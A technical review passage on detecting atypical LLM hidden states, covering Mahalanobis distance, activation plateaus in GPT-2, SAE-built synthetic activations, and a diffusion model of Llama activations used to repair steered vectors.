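|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,023 | 15,200 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,050 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 1,140 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 | 1,035 |

With 2,048 reference states, a threshold based on those states' own scores would flag almost every new text, including ordinary ones. The relative distance reduces this problem if both Gaussians are fitted to the same number of samples, as in the 2022 experiments, because both of its terms are then inflated by about the same amount on average.

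A covariance matrix estimated from d or fewer samples in d dimensions has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection when the covariance is estimated from 60 examples. In 768 dimensions, 60 examples vary in at most 59 directions. The pseudoinverse, a common substitute for the inverse, gives the other 709 directions a weight of zero, so moving a vector any distance along them would not change its score. All 60 reference states would also have the same distance from the mean, however unusual some of them were.

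Shrinkage is a better remedy. The Ledoit-Wolf estimator mixes the sample covariance Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance over all directions. The method sets α between 0 and 1 to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. Every variance moves towards the average, so none is zero and the inverse exists.

Outlier dimensions can distort this average. If one of 1,024 directions has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the average is 10.8, and an α of 0.1 roughly doubles the estimated variance in the ordinary directions. Standardising each coordinate first avoids most of this distortion if the outlier lies on a coordinate axis. The detector in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) standardises its 77 features before shrinkage. But the paper finds that shrinkage can't fully repair the distance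 when the useful signal is in high-variance directions, because dividing by the variance makes that signal small.

More samples don't help if the data aren't Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) links the uneven results of Mahalanobis distance in image models to large differences in vector length. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian improved detection across 44 models. In a pre-norm language model, this would discard little that the next block can use, but the score would no longer reflect abnormal vector lengths.

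### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) claim in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that pre-trained language models are almost perfect at recognising text from another domain. They used RoBERTa without further training and took the start token's hidden state in the second-to-last layer. This works because RoBERTa's start token can attend to the whole text. In a Llama model, the start token's hidden state would be the same for every text. The in-domain set was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished these posts from six other datasets with an AUROC of 1.000, and from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.990. Fine-tuning on the in-domain topics lowered these scores.

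The claim holds only when the texts come from different datasets. When Uppaal and colleagues split a single news dataset into familiar and unfamiliar topics, the AUROC fell to 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour distance. On this split, fine-tuning on the familiar topics raised the scores to about 0.88 and 0.92.

The angles between hidden states explain the difference. In the pre-trained model, the average hidden states of different newsgroup topics were only 1.5 degrees apart, while individual posts were about 4.3 degrees from their topic's average. The model thus puts a whole dataset in one tight cluster, which makes it easy to separate datasets but hard to separate topics within a dataset.

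*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar but milder contrast in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the last token's hidden state, scored at least 0.99 at distinguishing one dataset from another, and 0.895 to 0.959 at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar banking or travel requests.

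They conclude that cosine distance is the better detector and that large models' hidden states must be isotropic. Before fine-tuning, however, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 10 of their 16 comparisons. Cosine distance had its clearest advantage after fine-tuning on one example per class, where it scored 0.954 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5. If the covariance was estimated from those same examples, it was zero, because each example equals its class mean, and the result is not evidence of isotropy. Cosine distance can also rank texts well in an anisotropic space if the shared component is nearly constant.

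### Text length and reversed rankings

Datasets differ in text length and format as well as subject, and a detector may respond mainly to length or format. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested for the effect of length in Qwen3-0.6B by comparing normal and anomalous texts of similar length. One existing score, which measures how hidden states spread and drift across layers, fell from an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.530 on spam messages, and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training). The matching kept only some of the texts, so part of the drop may come from the change in sample.

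Saghir then summarised each text with nine features of how its hidden states change between layers, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from normal texts. This distance detected spam and jailbreaks with length-matched AUROCs of about 0.85. On hate speech it scored only 0.444, which means hateful messages were closer to normal texts than harmless messages were more often than not. A linear classifier using the same features scored 0.644, so the features contained some useful information about hate speech.

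The average squared distance of a group of texts from the reference mean has two parts:

average D² = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

The hate-speech group had a more distant centre but a smaller spread, and the smaller spread had the larger effect. When Saghir expanded the group until the spreads matched, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The reversal also appeared with toxic comments and irony, but not in ten earlier evaluations. Five of those showed clear detection and five were inconclusive.

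The problem could be worse with whole hidden states. In 4,096 dimensions, a group with the normal mean but 5% less variance in every direction has an average D² about 205 below normal. Its mean would have to be more than 14 standard deviations away to bring its average D² back to normal.

### Separate encoders in *Trust the Typical*

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to protect language models from harmful prompts. Its detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts that differ from them. It uses three separate text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) rather than the hidden states of the model it protects. Each encoder turns the prompt into a unit-length vector. For each encoder, the detector computes four statistics about the prompt's nearest neighbours, and a density model scores all 12 numbers.

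In a simpler comparison on encoder vectors, the Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe text with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance from the mean. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark of offensive messages, the full detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing system flagged 75.2%.

The safe prompts in these tests come from instruction datasets and the harmful ones from the benchmarks, many of which consist of social-media posts. A detector could therefore do well just by recognising the style of social-media posts. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer false alarms than older methods on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which is better evidence that their detector responds to more than style.

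The paper reports that safe texts' distances from their mean closely follow the thin-shell distribution expected of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian. If the hidden-state vectors all had length 1, as in the rest of the method, this is weak evidence that they are Gaussian. The distance of a unit vector from the mean depends only on its component along the mean, and almost any bell-shaped spread of that component would fit.

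### Natural texts and artificial vectors

All the unusual examples in these experiments came from real text. The results therefore show that the natural hidden states of different texts are often separable, but they don't show that a distance score can recognise an artificial vector.

Many of the scores also describe a whole text instead of a single hidden state. If a researcher edits one token's hidden state in a 500-token text, the average hidden state moves by only 1/500 of the edit. Differences between natural texts affect many tokens at once, so averaging shrinks them much less, but it can still hide them. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, normal two-token texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unusual ones have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average about (0, 0). Hofmann and colleagues' method replaces the plain average with learned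 weighted averages that can focus on particular tokens, and raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.690 to 0.975.

The distance detectors also set no lower limit, so a vector exactly at the in-domain mean would get the best possible Mahalanobis score.

Subtracting the background can make artificial vectors even harder to detect. In the example with 1,024 dimensions, moving a vector by 100 standard deviations along one of the 1,014 shared directions would add about 10,000 to D² but leave the relative distance unchanged. The move makes the vector less plausible as in-domain text and as background text by the same amount.

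## Random and synthetic vectors that match real statistics in GPT-2

Distance scores compare a vector with a stored set of hidden states. We can also put the vector into the model and see how the later layers respond. Experiments that do this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 entries per hidden state, show that random vectors drawn to match the mean and covariance of real hidden states don't behave like real ones.

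### Plateaus around real hidden states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran ten-token texts through the model and edited the last token's hidden state just before the second layer. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the edit (p) and after it (q):

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero if the predictions don't change, and it grows as they move apart.

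Heimersheim and Mendel started some runs from a real hidden state and others from a random vector, drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real hidden states. They then moved the starting vector towards another random vector, either in a straight line or by rotating it at constant length. When they started from a real hidden state, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately when they started from a random vector. They call the flat stretch around a real hidden state an activation plateau.

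Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that hidden states at this layer have a norm of about 56 and typically lie a distance of about 40 apart. Rotating a vector of norm 56 by 40 degrees moves it by 2 × 56 × sin 20°, or about 38, so the plateau in a random direction extends about as far as the typical distance to another real hidden state.

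Matching the mean and covariance made the comparison much stricter. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random lies mostly along those in which they hardly vary. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing hidden states in such a direction had far less effect than pushing them towards matched random vectors. With unmatched vectors, the experiment might have shown only that GPT-2 is insensitive to these low-variance directions.

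A Mahalanobis test wouldn't flag the matched vectors, because they have typical distances by construction. Yet the model responds differently to them than to real activations, so the Gaussian must lack some finer structure. At this early layer, hidden states of the same word probably still form tight clusters, which a single Gaussian can't represent.

Heimersheim and Mendel admit that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly away from its usual hidden states. That would weaken their theory of how the model computes, but a test for atypical vectors requires such odd behavior.

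### Moving towards another real hidden state

The theory concerns superposition, the idea that a model stores more features (concepts such as "French" or "past tense") than it has dimensions. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so an active feature also produces weak false signals for many others, which the model has to suppress. A random push would spread over thousands of features and stay below the suppression threshold in each, whereas a push towards another real hidden state would go into perhaps a few hundred features and cross the threshold sooner.

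A second experiment seemed to confirm this. Moving one real hidden state towards another changed the output earlier than moving it towards a matched random vector. But in September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the work expressing less confidence in this result because of a flaw in the baseline.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) explain the flaw. The direction from a hidden state x to a target t is t − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. They compared such directions with "mixtures", which are differences between two vectors other than x. This time they edited the hidden state at every position before the seventh layer, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

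Directions that subtracted x changed the output more than mixtures did. Lee and Heimersheim link this to earlier work at Anthropic, where removing a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it. Real targets still had more effect than matched random ones when the direction subtracted x, but the difference almost disappeared with mixtures.

But the subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both original directions involved subtracting x. Some property of a real target must also matter, and Giglemiani and colleagues' results, described below, suggest what it might be.

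### Errors of sparse autoencoders

Lee and Heimersheim also reexamined a finding by Gurnee about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct hidden states imperfectly. At every layer of GPT-2 small, replacing hidden states with their SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions had slightly smaller norms than the originals, but that didn't explain the larger change in predictions.

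The gap between SAE errors and random errors stayed above twofold at the edited token even when only one token in the text was replaced. So it can't be due only to SAE errors at different tokens resembling one another and adding up in a way that random errors don't. Many reconstructions did no more harm than random errors, while others did far more.

The random errors in this experiment were equally likely to point in any direction. When Lee and Heimersheim instead drew errors from mixtures of real or matched random vectors, these errors generally did about as much harm as the SAE errors. The harm was almost equal at the layer they studied most closely, but the match varied considerably between layers.

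A made-up example shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose a model reads mainly 50 of its 768 directions. An error of length 1 in a uniformly random direction has about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50, so the part the model reads has a length of about 0.26. If hidden states have 90% of their variance in the same 50 directions, then for an error of the same length with their covariance, that part has a length of about 0.95, which is 3.7 times as much.

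SAE errors are still not random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the hidden state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its norm. The later section on a diffusion model uses the Fréchet distance to compare the distribution of reconstructions with that of real hidden states.

### Building hidden states from SAE directions

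If hidden states are sums of SAE directions, we might be able to build realistic ones by adding up suitable directions. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this at the layer Heimersheim and Mendel had used. There, a real hidden state that the SAE rebuilds well uses about 21 directions, and the strongest one accounts for about half of the total strength.

Each recipe starts from a real hidden state and replaces its SAE directions with others of the same strengths. The simplest picks the replacements at random. Another picks directions that are active about as often as the originals. The "structured" recipe also controls angles. Its new strongest direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the old one, which is the average similarity between two real hidden states at this layer after subtracting the SAE's offset. It then picks the other directions so that their angles to the new strongest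 one match those in the original hidden state.

Giglemiani and colleagues moved real hidden states towards these synthetic vectors and recorded the point where the final layer's hidden state changed fastest. The KS statistic in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these points and the one for real targets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical.

| Target | Distance moved at fastest change | KS, by distance moved | KS, by fraction of the way |
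|---|---|---|---|
| Real hidden state | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched Gaussian vector | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random SAE directions | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SAE directions of similar frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The structured vectors are clearly the most realistic when we measure by distance moved. But the vectors matched only for frequency lie further from the starting point, which delays the change. If we instead measure the fraction of the way to the target, the structured vectors no longer do better than random SAE directions. According to the paper's text, accounting for frequency helps on this measure too, but its figures show the opposite. Much of the benefit of controlling the angles therefore seems to come from putting the target at a realistic distance.

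All the SAE-built targets were closer to real targets on both measures than the Gaussian vectors were. The last column also helps explain the puzzle in Lee and Heimersheim's results. Every path has removed the same share of the original hidden state at a given fraction of the way, yet the change came on average 52% of the way to a real target and 65% of the way to a Gaussian one.

Plateaus could explain the difference. When both ends are real hidden states, both have a plateau, and the jump should come halfway on average because either end could equally well be the start. A Gaussian target has no plateau, so the original hidden state dominates for longer. A mixture direction doesn't lead to a real hidden state, which may be why real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect.

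Giglemiani and colleagues started from real and synthetic vectors, moved each one towards a random vector, and recorded when the final layer's hidden state had changed by more than 20. Real hidden states had the flattest plateaus. The structured vectors were about as sensitive as matched Gaussian vectors, and the vectors matched only for frequency were more sensitive than both.

SAE reconstructions of real hidden states did have plateaus, so the SAE's errors can't explain the failure. The problem must be the choice of directions. None of the recipes accounts for which directions tend to occur together. For example, a recipe could combine an SAE direction for French text with one for Python code, each at a realistic strength, even though the two might never occur together in a real hidden state.

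### Whether softmax produces the plateaus

A flat stretch in the KL divergence isn't by itself good evidence of a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues found a similar step-like curve when they edited the hidden state after the last layer, where only the final conversion into probabilities remains. They suspect that the KL divergence or softmax produces this shape.

Suppose a model considers two tokens equally likely, and we steadily increase the difference between their logits. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.001 nats when the difference is 0.1, 0.12 when it is 1, and 1.3 when it is 4. The curve starts flat because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so doubling a very small change roughly quadruples the divergence. The flat stretch can be much longer if one token already has nearly all the probability.

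But softmax can't explain the results measured directly on hidden states. Giglemiani and colleagues used the straight-line distance between final-layer hidden states, before any softmax over the vocabulary, and still found that real hidden states were less sensitive than random ones. The "plateau" before the jump in their curves is a steady, shallow slope. Heimersheim also reported that the difference between real and random vectors disappeared when the edit came at the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers in between must produce that difference.

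### Where the plateaus arise

Janiak and colleagues, who mixed real hidden states in the experiments described in the first section, call the areas of nearly constant output "stable regions". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed abruptly between prompts that lead to different continuations, but almost linearly between similar ones, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". They infer that similar prompts share a region. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these distinguish even very similar prompts.

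The boundaries sharpened during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. The regions also seem to be large, because hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feed-forward block switched between positive and negative gate values while the output jumped only once.

In 2025, researchers investigated what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They found that every layer sharpens the boundary a little, so the number of layers between the edit and the measurement matters most. If each layer made the middle of the curve 1.1 times as steep, 30 layers would make it about 17 times as steep.

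Fixing the attention blocks' outputs at their average over the whole path changed the plateaus little, but doing the same to the feed-forward blocks removed them. The feed-forward blocks were also most sensitive to their inputs at the plateau boundaries. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, which suggests that they don't require normalisation, although that version was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2.

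### Robustness without superposition

One commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's work argued that plateaus would exist even without superposition. A model that predicts well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so training should make it insensitive to small changes around real hidden states. Training puts no such pressure on the model around vectors it never produces. If the model also reads information along particular directions, pushes along those directions will have more effect than pushes in random directions.

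Heimersheim agreed that the results don't show superposition, but replied that this account explains why a model should be robust, not how that robustness works. Some mechanism must still shrink the disturbance as it passes through the layers. The 2025 results place that mechanism mostly in the feed-forward blocks, but they don't show whether it acts on individual features.

If the commenter's explanation is correct, plateaus could help detect artificial vectors. They would form because training makes the model robust around the hidden states it encounters, so a plateau around a vector would be a sign that the vector resembles one of those states.

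### Tests on newer models

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026) examined plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers rotated real hidden states at an early layer and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. They compared SAE directions and random differences between hidden states with "contrastive" directions, each the average difference between two sets of matched prompts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin translations.

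Contrastive directions changed the later hidden state at much smaller angles than the other directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the researchers consider evidence against the idea that SAEs find the features a model computes with. The plateau also appeared in Qwen3's output, which started to change at about the same angle as the later hidden state. At about 20 degrees, roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

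The plateaus in Gemma are surprising because Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. The two experiments differ in method, and possibly in the version of Gemma, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), asks whether a model treats some directions differently from their mixtures. Suppose that reaching a fixed response takes a push of a₁ along one direction alone, or b₁ along a perpendicular one alone. The researchers pushed along both at once and fitted the amounts a and b that reached the same response to

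(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the points (a, b) lie on an ellipse and neither direction is special. With a larger p, an equal mixture needs a longer push than either direction alone. Error correction that protects individual features should therefore give a p above 2.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean p | Extra length needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 4% |
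| Chosen for a large later effect | 2.21 | 3% |
| Random differences between hidden states | 2.05 | 1% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 1% |

The last column follows from the formula if both directions are equally sensitive. The greatest possible value is 41%, so even contrastive directions are only slightly privileged. But the result is consistent, since the mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in six model families and under many changes to the method.

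The SAE result is consistent with the earlier study, because a direction can need a large push and still need a smaller one than its mixtures do. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature, since the researchers report that searching for directions with a high p turns up some that don't otherwise behave like features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction* also notes that plateaus may reflect learned robustness, or a tendency to pull hidden states back towards the curved surface where real ones lie.

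Both studies of newer models started from real hidden states and varied only the direction of the perturbation. So the evidence that sums of SAE directions and random vectors matched to real statistics lack normal plateaus still comes only from an early layer of GPT-2 small.

### Response to perturbation as a test

To test an unfamiliar vector, we can insert it into the model, rotate it by increasing angles towards several matched random vectors, and record how fast a late hidden state changes. We can then repeat this with real hidden states from the same layer and kind of position. If the late hidden state changes much faster around the unfamiliar vector than around the real ones, the vector is probably atypical. This test can detect atypical vectors that pass every check on norm, mean and covariance, but it requires many runs of the model for each vector.

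Rotating a vector is safer than adding a perturbation of fixed length, which would barely turn a very long vector and so make it seem to have a good plateau. Direction also tends to matter more than length for prediction. In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changing direction raised the loss up to 43 times as much as changing length, although other architectures behaved differently.

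A vector can pass the test without being a real hidden state. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments, the jump between two real hidden states usually came 30% to 70% of the way from one to the other, so a mixture with 10% of another hidden state is still well inside the original's plateau.

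## A diffusion model trained on a billion Llama activations

Matched Gaussian vectors and sums of SAE directions each reproduce only part of the distribution of hidden states. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the whole distribution from examples. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to generate hidden states. Such a model learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new examples.

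### Flow matching

The training method is a form of diffusion called flow matching. We take a hidden state z, a vector ε of independent standard Gaussian numbers and a random t between 0 and 1, and mix the two vectors:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

The network receives z_t and t, and predicts ε − z, the direction from the hidden state to the noise. The loss is the average squared error per coordinate.

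Many combinations of hidden state and noise give the same mixture, so the network can't recover ε − z exactly. Its best prediction is the average of ε − z over these combinations, weighted by how likely they are. This average depends on which hidden states are common, so a network can predict it well only if it captures the distribution of hidden states.

To generate a new vector, we start from pure noise at t = 1 and move towards t = 0 in small steps. At each step from t to a smaller t′, we add the network's prediction û multiplied by t′ − t, which is negative:

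z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t)

The model samples in many small steps because a single best guess would be too close to the mean. Suppose a coordinate and the noise added to it each have a variance of 1. The best guess of the original value is then half the noisy one, and these guesses have a standard deviation of only 0.71. Sampling in many steps restores the standard deviation to 1.

### Data and standardisation

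Luo and colleagues ran text from FineWeb, a large set of web pages, through two Llama models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and collected a billion hidden states from the middle layer of each. They used every position in each document except the start marker, which in Llama models has extreme values unlike those of other tokens. The diffusion model therefore provides no information about hidden states at that position.

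The hidden states were standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before noise was added. Without this step, an outlier dimension would dominate the squared error, and the noise would obscure coordinates that vary little.

The network is a stack of feed-forward blocks like Llama's. It has no attention because it models one token at a time. The largest version for the smaller Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as that Llama, though it models only one layer. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

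### Loss and compute

On the smaller Llama, Luo and colleagues trained networks with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute C, measured in arithmetic operations, followed a power law:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

Even a perfect model would have a positive loss because the noise is random, and the estimated minimum is 0.52. Halving the gap between the loss and this minimum takes about 60 times as much compute. The formula gives a loss of about 0.76 at the compute of the largest run.

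We can compare this figure with the loss for Gaussian data, where the best prediction has an exact formula. The smallest possible loss for a direction with variance λ, averaged over t, is (π/2)√λ. If standardised hidden states had independent Gaussian coordinates, their minimum loss would be 1.57, so real coordinates are clearly not independent Gaussians.

But a correlated Gaussian could also have a low loss. If a tenth of the directions had a variance of 9.1 and the rest 0.1, the minimum loss would be about 0.92. So a loss of 0.76 doesn't by itself show that the network learned more than the covariance. To show that, we would need the minimum loss for a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real hidden states, which Luo and colleagues don't report.

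### Fréchet distance

To check the generated vectors, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 of them with 50,000 real hidden states, using the Fréchet distance:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

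| Compared with real hidden states | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real hidden states | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated vectors, best model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The first row is the sampling floor, the distance that remains between two finite samples of real hidden states. We can't compare the two columns directly, because the distance depends on the scale of the hidden states and the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, doubling the number of dimensions roughly quadruples the floor.

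In the smaller Llama, the generated vectors exceed the floor by 0.31, compared with 1.77 for the SAE reconstructions. The difference is far less impressive in the larger Llama, which Luo and colleagues used for most of their steering experiments, where the excesses are 3.33 and 4.31. The comparison favours the SAE in one respect, since the SAE starts from real hidden states while the diffusion model starts from noise.

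When plotted along the two directions of greatest variance, generated vectors were almost indistinguishable from real ones after about 20 sampling steps. But SAE reconstructions looked equally realistic in the same kind of plot, so this is a weak test.

A bigger problem is that the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability in real data, and a model generates it from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The Fréchet distance between the two distributions is zero, although the model often produces values near 0, which never occur in the data.

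The matched Gaussian vectors from the GPT-2 experiments would therefore have a Fréchet distance close to the sampling floor, lower than the diffusion model's. They would also score better than SAE reconstructions, even though in GPT-2 the reconstructions had the plateaus that surround real hidden states and the Gaussian vectors did not.

The Fréchet distance can also miss differences in rare extreme values. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the distributions of hidden-state values in several language models are roughly Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. A generator could spread the same variance over all tokens instead of concentrating it in a few, and the distance would not change.

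It would be more informative to train a classifier to tell generated vectors from real ones, or to insert generated vectors into the language model and check whether they have normal plateaus. Luo and colleagues don't report either test.

### Replacing real hidden states

They did test how the language model responds to real hidden states passed through the diffusion model. They mixed each hidden state with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), removed the noise in 20 steps, and put the result back into the language model. They did this at every position except special tokens, in 2,048 web texts of up to 128 tokens. The table shows how much the language model's loss rose.

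| Replacement | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 0.198 | 0.222 |
| Noise added and removed | 0.051 | 0.086 |

For the base model, these figures correspond to perplexity increases of about 22% and 5%. The second column tests transfer, because the diffusion model and the SAE (from another team's earlier work) were both trained on the base model's hidden states.

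They suggest that SAE reconstructions do more damage because the reconstructions are less typical. But the two methods also keep different amounts of information, which alone could explain the result. The SAE represents a hidden state with a small number of active directions, while the diffusion model receives all 4,096 coordinates at half strength. With less noise, the diffusion model would keep more of the original vector, and at t = 0 the loss wouldn't rise at all. A low loss therefore shows that the replacement preserves what the later layers need, but not that it is more typical than the SAE's.

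### Correcting steered hidden states

The model's main use is repairing hidden states after steering. A strong steering vector often makes the text incoherent, perhaps because it produces hidden states that the later layers don't normally receive. To correct this, Luo and colleagues add the steering vector, mix the result with noise, and then remove the noise with the diffusion model. They adapted this from SDEdit, a method that makes crudely edited images look realistic. More noise allows a larger correction but erases more of the original content. They used a noise level of t = 0.5 and 20 denoising steps.

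The Gaussian case shows how the correction can work. If a direction has variance λ, adding noise at t = 0.5 and then removing it multiplies a push along that direction by √(λ / (1 + λ)), on average. The table shows the effect on a push of 10 units.

| Variance along the direction | Push after correction | In standard deviations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
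| 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 | 10 |

The correction leaves the push almost intact where hidden states naturally vary a lot, and removes most of it where they hardly vary. However, a push of 7 or 10 standard deviations is still extreme, so in this case one correction doesn't make the vector typical. A network that has learned more than the covariance might correct the vector better, but might also behave unpredictably on inputs far from its training data.

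Luo and colleagues tested the correction in three settings:

| Steering method | What they steered towards | Fluency measure |
|---|---|---|
| SAE directions, Llama 8B base | The descriptions of 500 SAE features | Language-model judge, 0 to 2 |
| Persona vectors, Llama 8B instruction-tuned | Evil, sycophancy and hallucination | Language-model judge, 0 to 100 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 8B base | Positive or negative sentiment | Llama's own prediction loss on the text |

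In all three, the correction made the concept stronger at the same fluency. The paper shows most of these results as curves, but it also gives some pairs of settings with matched fluency. For positive sentiment, uncorrected steering at 1.2 times the average length of a hidden state was as fluent as corrected steering at 1.6 times. For the evil persona, the matched coefficients were 2.0 uncorrected and 3.0 corrected, at a fluency of only 34 out of 100.

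These pairs are weak evidence by themselves. If the correction just shrank every push to 71% of its length, a coefficient of 1.6 would have the effect of 1.13, and 3.0 the effect of 2.1. Fluency would be about the same as at those lower coefficients, even though the vectors were no better. The curves are better evidence because uniform shrinkage can't give a stronger concept at the same fluency. But a correction that uses only the covariance, as in the Gaussian example, might also give a stronger concept at the same fluency. Luo and colleagues compare their method only with uncorrected steering, so we can't tell how much the diffusion model adds.

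The best evidence that the learned distribution matters comes from the smaller Llama, where diffusion models trained with more compute corrected steering better. Concept and fluency scores both improved as the diffusion loss fell. The benefit was mostly limited to steering vectors longer than the average hidden state.

### Fluency and typicality

A hidden state can be typical and still produce bad text. If we replace the hidden state of an English word with one from a French novel, the new vector is still a real activation, so a model of single hidden states should treat it as typical. But it doesn't fit the surrounding tokens, which the later layers also use. The diffusion model can't detect or repair this kind of mismatch because it corrects each token separately. Luo and colleagues list single-token modelling as a limitation.

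The fluency measures have problems too. The sentiment test measures fluency by Llama's own prediction loss, so repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the uncorrected steered text repeats a sentence about being a very good student and the corrected text doesn't, although the two settings have the same average fluency. The measure may therefore understate the benefit of the correction, but a few chosen examples aren't reliable evidence of this.

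Good steering does not require a model of typical hidden states either. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a flow that moves an unsteered hidden state to a steered one, guided by a written description of the concept. They trained it to make the language model predict suitable text, and the loss had no term that rewards realistic hidden states. On a benchmark that combines concept strength, instruction following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, the flow scored 1.015 for new concepts in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for putting the concept in the prompt. Fluency stayed high across a wide range of steering strengths.

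The experiment suggests that context matters, because the score fell from 1.015 to 0.969 when Jin and colleagues removed the part of this flow that reads other positions. The flow may also keep hidden states typical as a side effect, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Concepts in single units

If the diffusion model has learned what kinds of hidden states exist, its internal units might correspond to recognisable concepts. Luo and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether an athlete plays baseball. For each task, they picked the single unit that best predicted the answer.

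| Source of the unit, Llama 8B | Average AUROC, best unit | Average AUROC, all units |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hidden state | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama's feed-forward units | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The diffusion model concentrates a concept in one unit better than the alternatives. But it has no advantage when a classifier can use all the units, so the concepts were already present in the hidden state.

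*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to models of protein sequences and compared the best diffusion units with SAE features. A linear combination of SAE features typically explained about three-quarters of the variance in one of these units. For most concepts, 20 SAE features together did as well as the diffusion unit. The diffusion model seems to organise much of the same information more compactly, which is useful for interpretation but is little evidence of whether its generated vectors are realistic.

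### The loss as a score for one vector

A trained diffusion model could also be used to score how typical a new vector is. We would mix the vector with noise many times, at different values of t, and average the model's squared prediction error. Luo and colleagues mention this only as a future direction. They note that researchers already use the diffusion loss to measure how typical an image is, and suggest that a high loss might indicate an unusual hidden state.

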